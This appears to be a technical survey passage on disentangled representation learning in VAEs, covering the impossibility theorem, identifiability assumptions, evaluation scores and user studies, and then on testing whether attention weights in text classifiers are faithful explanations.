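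A low total correlation doesn't show that a code is disentangled, because a code that ignores the input has a total correlation of zero. Penalising total correlation also works against the correct code when the true factors are dependent, since that code must be dependent too. For two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, the correct code has a total correlation of 0.51 nats, which the penalty can lower only by mixing the factors or discarding information about them. Chen and colleagues tested the beta-TCVAE on synthetic faces with uneven and correlated combinations of two pose angles. It could still separate the angles, but was less likely to succeed than when every combination was equally common.

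A single factor can also need two latent variables. For example, the angles 1° and 359° are close on a circle but far apart on a line. Representing an angle by its sine and cosine solves this, but the penalty discourages it because the two numbers are strongly dependent. *Disentangling Granularity* splits total correlation further, into dependence between groups of latent variables and dependence within them. Penalising only the dependence between groups would allow the sine and cosine to share a group without being penalised for their dependence on each other.

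### A linear example

With a linear encoder and decoder, we can calculate exactly what β does. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, found the best solution for any such model. It encodes a direction in the data only if the variance along that direction exceeds β times the noise variance assumed by the decoder. For example, if the data are two-dimensional and Gaussian, with a variance of 5 along one axis and 2 along the other, and the decoder assumes a noise variance of 1 in each direction, the model encodes both directions when β = 1 but only the first when β = 4.

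For a surviving direction, the decoder's weight is √(v − β) and the noise in the code has variance β/v. The information and the average squared error follow from these.

| Direction | β | Decoder weight | Noise in the code | Information | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Variance 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Variance 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 4 |
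| Variance 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Raising β from 1 to 4 triples the total error, from 2 to 6. Most of the increase comes from the direction the model still encodes. If the decoder receives the encoder's mean without noise, it reconstructs a point at (3, 1) as (2.4, 0.5) when β is 1 and as (0.6, 0) when β is 4. The squared decoder weight, v − β, follows the same rule as a weight under an L1 penalty.

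Total correlation and mismatch are zero in both solutions, so the divergence consists entirely of the information term. The larger β therefore doesn't make the latent variables more independent. A beta-TCVAE with β = 4 would keep the solution for β = 1, because that solution has no total correlation to penalise.

When the second direction disappears, its latent variable has the same distribution for every input, a condition called posterior collapse. This is easy to detect because the variable's average divergence is close to zero. Wang and Ziyin found similar behaviour in a nonlinear VAE with five latent variables trained on handwritten digits. As β rose past the thresholds from the linear theory, the generated digits became blurrier and less varied. At a β of about 5, the model produced the same image every time. They argue that losing some latent variables can be useful because it removes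 weak directions that may be mostly noise, but it can also remove a factor that matters to people but changes few pixels.

The threshold depends on β multiplied by the noise variance, so a value of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the data. Multiplying all pixel values by 10 multiplies the variances by 100. If the noise variance stayed at 1, the model would then easily keep both directions with a β of 4. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, make the related point that changing β in a Gaussian VAE has the same effect on training as changing the noise variance, given a suitable learning rate. A value of β from one study may therefore be far too high or too low for another dataset.

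Lucas and colleagues also showed that the best linear VAE aligns its latent variables with the axes of greatest variance, provided the variances differ. This happens because the encoder adds independent noise to each latent variable. With variances of 5 and 2 and β = 1, the best amounts of noise are 0.2 and 0.5. If we rotate the code by 45°, the best noise is correlated across the two latent variables. The encoder can't produce correlated noise, so the objective rises by about 0.10. This increase is proportional to β as long as the model still encodes both directions, so a higher β can help align the code.

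If both variances are 5, the best noise is 0.2 in every direction, and rotating the code doesn't change the loss. The axes are then arbitrary, and another training run may produce different ones. When the variances are close but not equal, the loss still depends only very weakly on rotation. With variances of 5 and 4.9, a rotation of 45° raises it by only about 0.00005.

Even well-defined axes may not be the ones we want. In measurements of people, the direction of greatest variance might combine height and weight, because tall people tend to be heavier. A linear VAE would then give one latent variable to overall size and another to the remaining difference in build. These variables would be stable across runs, but neither would represent height or weight alone.

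### The impossibility theorem

The problem extends well beyond equal variances. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone can't determine the factors. They showed that if z consists of two or more independent factors and has a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

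For Gaussian factors, f can be a rotation. Let z₁ be an object's position and z₂ its size, both independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and define a second code by

y₁ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

y₂ = −0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

y₁ and y₂ each have variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Since they are Gaussian, they are independent and have the same distribution as the original factors. A decoder that first undoes the rotation and then draws the object produces the same images with the same probabilities. But if the object grows by 1 without moving, y₁ changes by 0.8 and y₂ by 0.6, so neither latent variable represents size or position alone.

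No one can tell from the images alone whether z or y generated them. A code that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. Total correlation can't distinguish z from y because it is zero for both.

The proof extends this to other distributions, such as the uniform, by converting each factor separately into a Gaussian, applying a rotation that mixes all of them, and converting the results back to the original distributions. Choosing a prior without rotational symmetry is therefore not enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

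The theorem shows that no method using only unlabelled examples can find the true factors for every possible way of generating the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this holds even with infinitely many examples, whereas some supervised methods are certain to find the right answer with that much data.

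It doesn't rule out success on a particular dataset. Real images may come from a restricted class of processes, and a method may favour the right code among those that fit equally well. Such a preference, or inductive bias, has to suit both the model and the data. In the linear VAE, the bias comes from the independent noise, which makes the model choose the axes of greatest variance. This choice is correct only if the true factors lie along those axes.

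The theorem also doesn't estimate how often existing methods fail, and it doesn't apply when there are labels or other information about the factors. An entangled code can still be useful for prediction, even though we can't read one property from one number, because y contains all the information in z and a classifier can undo the rotation if it has labels.

Since z and y can have the same reconstruction error and the same divergence, a good value of the training objective doesn't guarantee that a code is disentangled. Chen and colleagues trained beta-TCVAE several times, changing only the random initialisation, and found that about half of the runs scored fairly well for disentanglement while the other half could still do poorly.

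### Labels, pairs and auxiliary variables

The simplest source of extra information is a small number of labels. Suppose one image is labelled with its true factors, (1, 0). The correct code matches the label, while the rotated code is (0.6, −0.8), so penalising the distance between code and label rules out the rotation. A real decoder can bend the code as well as rotate it, so ruling out these changes takes more labels, spread over the range of each factor. Researchers can include the labels in the training objective or set them aside to choose among trained models.

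Pairs of examples can replace labels. Two photographs might show the same object at different sizes, with everything else unchanged. Their codes differ in one latent variable if each variable represents a single factor, but in two if the codes are rotated so that size is mixed with another factor. Training can therefore penalise the number of latent variables that change within a pair. This requires knowing that few factors changed, but not which ones or by how much. Consecutive video frames could provide such pairs, since most properties of a scene stay the same from one frame to the next.

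*Disentanglement in Difference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses image pairs made by a generator network instead of pairs collected from the world. The method starts with a random code and slightly changes one latent variable to get a second code, then changes a different latent variable of the original code to get a third. The generator draws an image from each code. Another network encodes the difference between the first and second images and the difference between the first and third, and training pushes these two encodings apart. Different latent variables should therefore cause visibly different kinds of change.

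Zhang and colleagues report better disentanglement scores than earlier methods on two standard sets of synthetic images. But their pairs differ in one of the model's latent variables, not in one true factor. If the generator uses the rotated code y, changing y₁ and changing y₂ also produce two different kinds of image. The method therefore has no information that could get around the theorem, so its success must come from the inductive biases of its networks and the nature of the test images. The method does replace statistical independence with a goal closer to what people mean by separate properties.

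*Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses outside measurements to help model how people drive a racing car or bat in baseball. Each person has a code divided into slices, one for each part of the skill, and the model predicts the person's movements by blending examples of novice and expert behaviour. Measurements chosen with experts supervise the slices. For example, steering smoothness represents control of the car, and the spread of a driver's gaze represents visual attention.

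Some training steps replace one slice of a person's code with the same slice from someone else. If the control slice comes from a smoother driver, the predicted driving must match that driver's smoothness. No recording exists for the mixed code, so the step leaves out the reconstruction error and checks only the measurement for the swapped slice. This trains the model so that the slice affects the right measurement. It doesn't directly penalise side effects on the other measurements, so a user should check for these separately. Schrum and colleagues report that the codes separated the skills better than the comparison methods did and improved predictions of an instructor's feedback by 10%.

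Nonlinear independent component analysis, which studies how to recover independent signals from a nonlinear mixture, offers another way to separate the factors. It uses an auxiliary variable, something observed alongside each example that changes how the factors vary, such as the time, the place or the person being recorded. The factors must be independent once we know the auxiliary variable, and their distributions must change enough with it for the method to separate them.

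In the example of position and size, suppose that position varies more in one set of recordings, so that z₁ has a variance of 4 and z₂ still has a variance of 1. The two factors remain independent within this set, but the rotated variables y₁ and y₂ are not independent, because their covariance is now −0.48 × 4 + 0.48 × 1 = −1.44. A method that requires independence within each set can therefore reject the rotated code without labels for position or size. The auxiliary variable would not help if both variances quadrupled, because the rotated variables would stay uncorrelated.

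### Assumptions about the decoder

Without extra information about the examples, we have to assume something about how the factors produce the data. One such assumption is local orthogonality, which means that small, separate changes to two latent variables change the pixels in perpendicular directions. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) showed that the independent noise in a VAE's encoder pushes the decoder towards local orthogonality, which explains much of what VAEs already do.

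Suppose a decoder has two output pixels. Nudging z₁ changes them by (2, 0), and nudging z₂ changes them by (0, 1). The dot product of these changes is zero, so the decoder is orthogonal. A decoder for the rotated code y would change the pixels by (1.2, 0.8) and (−1.6, 0.6), whose dot product is −1.44, so requiring orthogonality rules out the rotated code. It would not if the original changes were (2, 0) and (0, 2), because the rotated changes, (1.2, 1.6) and (−1.6, 1.2), would also be perpendicular, as in the linear example with equal variances.

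In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) tested how much orthogonality matters by removing it. They compared a beta-VAE with a version whose encoder could produce correlated and irregular noise, keeping the rest of the objective the same. The more flexible encoder can match the prior better, so disentanglement should have improved if independence were what mattered. Instead, a common disentanglement score (0 to 1) fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on one set of synthetic images and from 0.53 to 0.18 on another, averaged over ten runs. The ordinary beta-VAE's scores varied greatly between runs, but four other measures also fell.

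Simon and colleagues also proved that if the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, an orthogonal decoder determines them up to their order and the scale of each. At most one factor can be Gaussian because a decoder can remain orthogonal after a rotation, as in the case of equal changes. The proof also needs the technical condition that any interaction between factors shows when they vary one at a time.

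A second version requires only that every combination of factor values be possible, not that the factors be independent. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for example, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. This condition can also distinguish between descriptions that are both orthogonal. We can describe a ball's position on a rectangular field by its distances along two sides, or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both descriptions are orthogonal, but the largest possible distance from the centre depends on the direction, so only the distances along the sides can take every combination of values.

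The researchers trained 720 models on synthetic data with up to nine factors. They used normalising flows, which are invertible networks without a VAE's encoder noise. The models fitted the data equally well with and without a penalty for non-orthogonal changes, but only those with the penalty recovered the factors, often almost perfectly. Dependent factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones.

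Simon and colleagues present these results as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The new proof covers only orthogonal ways of generating data, so the results don't contradict the theorem, which is about arbitrary ones. The experiments also used data built to satisfy the assumptions, so they don't show whether the properties people care about in real images have perpendicular effects. There are likely exceptions. For instance, moving a lamp and turning a face can both darken the same cheek.

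Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) studied decoders that nearly preserve distances, so that equal steps in the code cause roughly equal changes in the output. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, they proved that separately trained models with such decoders learn nearly the same code, apart from a rotation, reflection or shift. If the decoder stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the remaining difference is at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%, so the guarantee weakens quickly as distortion increases.

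Linear independent component analysis can then find the rotation. Two independent uniform factors fill a square, and rotating their code tilts it. The coordinates are then dependent, because a point at the far right corner can have only one height. The method turns the square until the coordinates are as independent as possible. It fails for two Gaussian factors, because their cloud of points looks the same at every angle once both are scaled to variance 1. The assumption about distances excludes the theorem's construction for uniform factors, which keeps the square upright but bends the space inside it.

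The resulting method is to train an ordinary autoencoder without a disentangling penalty, rescale its code so that the latent variables are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and apply linear independent component analysis. On synthetic benchmarks, Nelson and colleagues found this competitive with some of the best specialised methods. When they applied the analysis to a large model trained on microscope images of cells, it separated biological differences from batch effects (differences between laboratory runs), and the model then generalised better to new conditions.

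Nelson and colleagues distinguish between getting the same code in every run, which they call statistical identifiability, and recovering the factors that generated the data, which they call structural identifiability. Structural identifiability requires both the decoder and the process that generated the data to approximately preserve distances. Comparing codes across training runs is therefore a useful check on the method, but the codes can match and still represent the wrong factors.

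Even when all the assumptions hold, the proofs don't determine the order of the latent variables, but a few labelled examples can show which one represents size and which represents position. If the examples also show that one latent variable changes with two properties, or that several change with the same property, at least one assumption has failed or training hasn't reached the best solution.

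## Judging whether a representation is disentangled and readable

An entangled code can have the same training loss as a disentangled one, so researchers have to test the code after training. They usually start with data whose factors they know, most often synthetic images. They encode several thousand examples, keep the encoder's mean for each latent variable, and make a table of how strongly each latent variable relates to each factor. They then calculate one or more scores from the table. To interpret a score, they need to compare it with the score of a code made of random numbers and with scores from the same method trained with other random seeds. Testing whether people can read the code requires a separate study with human participants.

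### From a table to a score

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how far one latent variable stands out as the main carrier of each factor. Chen and colleagues proposed it together with the beta-TCVAE. For a factor f,

gap = (largest I(zⱼ; f) − second-largest I(zⱼ; f)) / H(f)

where I(zⱼ; f) is the mutual information between the latent variable zⱼ and the factor. H(f) is the factor's entropy, the most information that any latent variable could carry about it. MIG is the average gap over all factors. Researchers usually estimate it by sorting the values of each variable into 20 bins, as in *GDLAM* (2026), on pretraining for robots, and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026).

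In the rotated code that illustrated the impossibility theorem, position has a correlation of 0.6 with y₁ and −0.8 with y₂, so its mutual information with them is 0.22 and 0.51 nats. If the 20 bins are equally full, the entropy of position is ln 20, about 3.0 nats, and the gap is (0.51 − 0.22)/3.0, or about 0.10. Size has the same gap, whereas both gaps are 1 in the correct code.

Eastwood and Williams proposed three other scores in 2018: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, or DCI for short. To compute them, one trains a predictor for each factor, with all the latent variables as inputs, and records how important each latent variable is to each predictor. Dividing one latent variable's importances by their sum gives its shares p₁ to p_K for the K factors. Its disentanglement is

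D = 1 + Σₖ pₖ log_K pₖ

which is 1 if the latent variable matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With two factors and importances of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is −0.47, so D is 0.53. With importances of 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is −1 and D is 0. The score for the whole code is an average in which latent variables with more total importance count for more.

Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's shares across the latent variables, with the number of latent variables as the base of the logarithm. It is 1 when each factor depends on only one latent variable. Informativeness is how accurately the predictors recover the factors.

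The table gives idealised scores for five codes, each with two factors. For the rotated code, importance is the absolute size of the weights in a linear predictor. In the last code, each latent variable has a correlation of 0.5 with its factor.

| Code | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent variable per factor | 1 | 1 | 1 | high |
| Rotated code | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | high |
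| One latent variable stores both factors, the other is noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | high |
| Two angles, each stored as a sine and a cosine | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | high |
| One latent variable per factor, with much noise | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | low |

The third code gets a perfect MIG even though nobody could change one factor without changing the other. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that MIG really measures completeness, because it doesn't penalise a latent variable for carrying several factors. The fourth code is a sensible way to store angles, but MIG and completeness both penalise it.

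The last code has a lower MIG than the rotated one, even though it separates the factors perfectly. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) derives this effect for a linear model, in which MIG tends to zero as the code loses information. A low MIG can therefore result from too strong a penalty rather than from mixed factors. Informativeness distinguishes the two cases, so it is worth checking first.

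### When a high score is wrong

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested several scores on codes that they built directly from known factors, so any error came from the score and not from training. The scores included DCI disentanglement, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². MCC pairs each factor with one latent variable and averages the correlations. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a predictor, often a linear one, recovers from the whole code. Of the 62 papers they reviewed on related methods, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

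The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) becomes unreliable when there are fewer than about ten examples per latent variable, because the best of many chance correlations can be large. In one test with half as many latent variables as examples, a code of pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. Researchers can easily have too few examples when they study thousands of a language model's activations with a few hundred labelled texts. MCC also stayed at 1 when a code kept only one of ten factors, and it approached 1 for an entangled code when the factors were strongly correlated.

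DCI disentanglement failed in other ways. For one kind of entangled code, its score rose from about 0.42 when there were 1.5 times as many latent variables as factors to about 0.80 when there were ten times as many. When the factors were correlated, it scored entangled codes close to zero, which makes them hard to distinguish from codes that contain no information about the factors.

R² was the most resistant to noise and correlation, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But the rotated code also has an R² of 1, because a linear predictor can undo the rotation. For codes with more latent variables than factors, Joshi and colleagues found no single reliable score and advise using several. They also advise always reporting the scores of a random code of the same size. Their study doesn't show how often these problems occur in trained networks, since none of the codes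 came from training.

### The comparison of 14,000 models

Locatello and colleagues compared more than 12,000 models on seven data sets in the same 2019 paper in which they proved the impossibility theorem. The 2020 version covered more than 14,000 models on eight data sets. They trained six VAE methods on each data set, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) per strength. Every model had ten latent variables and the same architecture, and none was trained with labels.

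The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, averaged over scores and data sets, and no method was consistently best. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, more than the method did, and a good run at a poor strength often beat a bad run at a good one. The exact shares depend on which six strengths the researchers tried for each method.

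This would matter less if people could recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tested label-free measures such as the reconstruction error, the divergence from the prior and the total correlation, but none of them tracked the disentanglement scores reliably across data sets.

They also tried choosing the method and strength on a labelled data set and reusing them on other data sets. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones when both used a new seed.

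| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Settings that worked well on one data set helped much less on a new one. Even with a good setting, results still vary with the random seed, and someone without labels can't tell which of 50 runs turned out well.

Even MIG and DCI disentanglement, one of the most strongly correlated pairs of scores, could rank two models in opposite orders. On images of simple 3D shapes, a FactorVAE had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while a DIP-VAE-I had 0.33 and 0.94. The two codes looked about equally well separated when the researchers varied one latent variable at a time and inspected the images. Part of the disagreement between scores came from their formulas, and part came from the tables used to calculate them, which record how strongly each latent variable is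 related to each factor. Researchers can measure that relation by mutual information, by the importances in a decision-tree predictor or by the accuracy of a simple classifier, and the choice often changed the ranking even with the same formula. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally with both mutual information and decision-tree importances.

As the penalty strength rose, most methods reduced the total correlation of the noisy codes that the decoder receives in training, but the total correlation of the encoder's means often went up. Noise can hide the dependence between the means. Suppose two means each have a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each. The correlation of the noisy codes is only 0.09, so their total correlation is about 0.004 nats, compared with 0.83 for the means. DIP-VAE-I avoided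 the problem because it penalises the means directly.

Researchers had hoped that disentangled codes would let later models learn from fewer labelled examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained models to predict the factors from each code, then divided their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement didn't reliably raise this ratio, although decision trees showed some gain on the 3D shapes. The ratio is an imperfect measure, because a code that gives low accuracy at both sizes can still score well. Accuracies of 30% and 33% give 0.91, while 70% and 95% give 0.74. The models were also tested only on predicting the factors themselves. Locatello and colleagues cite other work in which disentangled codes reduced the number of examples needed for abstract visual reasoning.

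The comparison covered only VAEs trained without labels. Newer methods from Simon and colleagues and from Nelson and colleagues make training more reliable when their assumptions hold, but choosing among trained models still requires some labels. A hundred labelled examples may be enough to compute the scores, but Locatello and colleagues found the results much less stable than with 10,000.

### Whether people can read the code

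In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested latent representations on people. Participants saw a starting image and a target image, and had one slider for each latent variable. When they moved a slider, the decoder redrew the starting image. They had to adjust the sliders until it matched the target closely enough, but could skip a question after a time limit. Someone who understands what the sliders do can set each one once, while others have to search by trial and error.

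The first experiment used two datasets, one of simple shapes and one of curves made by adding a line to a sine wave. For each dataset, 15 online workers tried three models with five sliders each: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors.

| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
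| Shapes | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| Shapes | True factors | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Curves | True factors | 1 | 1 | 83% |

Participants tended to perform better with representations that had higher disentanglement scores, but a score doesn't directly measure how well people understand a representation. The two VAEs had the same DCI disentanglement, yet participants rated the one for shapes much harder to use (6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.1). One person found that two of its sliders moved the shape diagonally. Even with the true factors, participants failed a quarter of the questions about shapes.

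The second experiment used handwritten digits, which have no known list of factors, so nobody could compute DCI or MIG. Each of 105 online workers used one model. With five latent variables, completion rates were 38% for the autoencoder, 40% for the VAE, 62% for a beta-TCVAE and 73% for a beta-TCVAE also trained on digit labels. All ten students interviewed found the model trained with labels easier to understand than the autoencoder, largely because it let them choose the digit directly.

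The evidence that the penalty alone helps people is weaker than the evidence for labels. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they set a strict significance threshold. On the digits, even the difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the model with labels missed that threshold, although the difference in participants' distance from the target over time met it. They also excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions. That left 42% of participants for the hardest model and 88% for one of the easiest, so the completion rates probably overstate how well people did with the hard models.

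The result also depends on the task. In a simpler test, participants saw examples of low, medium and high values of one latent variable and guessed which group a new example belonged to. On the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. Interviews suggested that people matched the pictures by eye without trying to understand the latent variable. Some true factors are also hard to judge by eye. For example, a wave shifted by almost a full cycle looks nearly the same as one that hasn't moved.

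*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) describes three newer user studies of a sparse code for a model that links images and text. In the first, 23 people compared pairs of explanations for an image. In the second, 22 people chose which of six concepts were relevant to an image, and in the third, 21 people rated how well descriptions fitted an image. These tasks measure only plausibility because, unlike the people who used the sliders, participants didn't have to predict or control what the model does.

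### Disentanglement in recommendation models

An automatic measure of interpretability would be much cheaper than a user study. Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, used one to study five recommendation models on four data sets covering films, music, books and businesses. They reported correlations of 0.51 to 0.95 between disentanglement and interpretability, but found no consistent link between disentanglement and recommendation quality. MacridVAE, which was designed to disentangle users' intentions, gave the best recommendations but was the most disentangled model on only one data set. PureSVD, a much simpler model without a neural network, was the most disentangled on two.

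The study measured interpretability without human participants. The researchers trained a classifier to predict each factor from the code, as for DCI. They used LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for estimating how much each input contributes to a prediction, to measure how much each classifier relied on each latent variable. Their interpretability score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the classifiers' patterns of reliance. It is 0 when all the classifiers rely on the same latent variables to the same degree and 1 when no two classifiers share any.

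This is very close to what disentanglement already measures. If one classifier relies on two latent variables with importances of 0.9 and 0.1, and another with 0.1 and 0.9, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is 0.53, the same as the disentanglement score. LIME and SHAP calculate importance differently from DCI, so the agreement isn't automatic, but both scores summarise the same classifiers. The correlation therefore shows that two ways of measuring separation agree, not that people find the codes easier to read.

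The lack of a link between disentanglement and recommendation quality is more informative, because the two measures have little in common. It counts against both the claim that disentangled codes make better recommendations and the common belief that disentanglement necessarily reduces accuracy. However, the factors were uncertain. For three data sets, Dervishaj and colleagues grouped 100 popular tags into 20 clusters and assigned a user to a cluster if at least half of the user's items belonged to it. When they tried to reproduce an earlier study's disentanglement scores, theirs were 48% to 78% lower, and they couldn't obtain the original code to find out why.

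### Factors that span several latent variables or have no labels

When several latent variables together encode one factor, they can be identified and tested as a group. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) automates this for video, audio and other data that change over time. Its benchmark has six data sets and two methods for finding the groups. The first trains a classifier for each factor and selects the latent variables the classifier relies on most, which is fast but depends on good labels. The second swaps a set of latent variables between two examples, decodes the result and uses a classifier to identify which factor changed. This takes more computation but can find latent variables that affect a factor only in combination.

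Once the groups are known, one can swap a whole group between two examples and check that its factor changes while the others stay the same. If swapping the group for hair colour also changes the shirt, the code is still entangled. For one model, automatic matching did slightly better on this test than matching by hand, scoring 0.70 against 0.69. It makes sense to find the groups on one set of examples and test them on another, since a search through many combinations can find some that work by chance.

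If the factors are unknown, models can be used to propose them. Barami and colleagues used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to describe the differences between pairs of examples. A language model grouped the descriptions into factors, and the vision-language model then labelled every example. On 100 examples from real videos of people talking, the labels agreed with human ones 100% of the time for sex, 92% for background and 84% for hair colour, but only 63% for shirt colour. On two synthetic video data sets, this procedure gave almost the same ranking of disentangling methods as the true labels.

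The procedure can only find factors that the model can detect and describe, and it discards those that come up rarely. It is therefore better for checking whether a code is readable than for finding unfamiliar structure. It also can't make up for a poor code. On the real videos, the best disentangling method in the benchmark produced blurred faces, and swapping the latent variables that represented sex also affected the background.

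Another option is to create a factor by changing the inputs in a known way, for example by rotating an image through a known angle. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues, 2025) used such changes to test large pretrained image and speech models. It measured whether the size of the change can be recovered from the representation, how much the change alters the representation, and whether it affects what the representation encodes about other factors. Models that did equally well on ordinary prediction tasks could differ substantially on these measures. This method needs no human labels, but it covers only properties that someone knows how to change.

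There may also be more than one correct list of factors. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. A code that stores only temperature and current therefore loses no information, and one that stores all four is also correct. None of the scores they tested could detect that voltage is redundant, so a code that omits it may score lower even though voltage can be calculated from the other factors. Which list is better depends on what the reader wants to do with the code, and that has to be decided before computing any score.

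## Testing attention weights as explanations in text classifiers

An attention layer gives every word a weight, so people can easily shade a text by weight and read the darkest words as the reasons for a prediction. In 2019 several research groups tested whether that reading is faithful, and they disagreed. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out that the dispute mostly concerned simple classifiers built on recurrent networks, not transformers. Most of the tests are easy to repeat on any classifier of this kind.

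A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal vector after each word. The usual model in the dispute, a BiLSTM, reads the text in both directions and joins the two results, which gives a vector hᵢ for each word. The attention layer scores each vector by

sᵢ = v · tanh(Whᵢ + b)

where v, W and b are learned. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights aᵢ, and a last layer classifies the text from the weighted average Σ aᵢhᵢ. The model has only one attention layer, so there is no doubt about which weights to look at. But each hᵢ depends on the whole text. A large weight at the word "waste" is a weight on a vector that may also describe the words around it.

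### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when the word is deleted.

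They compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means the rankings put about 68% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

The table gives average correlations with the attention weights for some of the data sets. The Diabetes task is to tell from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient was diagnosed with diabetes. The simple encoder in the last column processes each word separately, without a recurrent network.

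| Data | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes, positive cases | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Questions about CNN news stories | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Artificial questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Across the data sets, the correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simple encoder. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's correlations are lower because its recurrence lets every word influence every vector, while the shading assigns each vector's weight to a single word.

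It's less clear that agreement with other measures of word importance is a fair standard for attention. Jain and Wallace argue that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. This makes attention the outlier, without assuming that either of the other measures is correct. Unimportant words add noise to any ranking, but that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

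In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with five newer importance measures, including LIME and two versions of SHAP. On a BiLSTM, they found the same pattern as Jain and Wallace. The measures had an average correlation of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, the measures correlated less with one another (0.11) than with attention (0.17). Jain and Wallace's 2019 argument against attention would therefore also rule out all of these measures.

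Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation can't measure the quality of an explanation unless the true ranking is known. Several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together make a pair of sentences contradictory, there may be no fact about which word matters more. A low correlation doesn't show which of two measures is wrong, but it does show that they aren't interchangeable, so a reader shouldn't present attention weights as a way to estimate gradients with less compute.

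### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also tested whether a model would have made the same prediction with different attention weights. They kept the vectors hᵢ fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and took the median change in the output. In one example, the model gave a negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with much of its attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, including some in which a single word had most of the weight.

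They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 0.69 on their scale. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the film review, the new weights moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the classifier's output was still 0.01.

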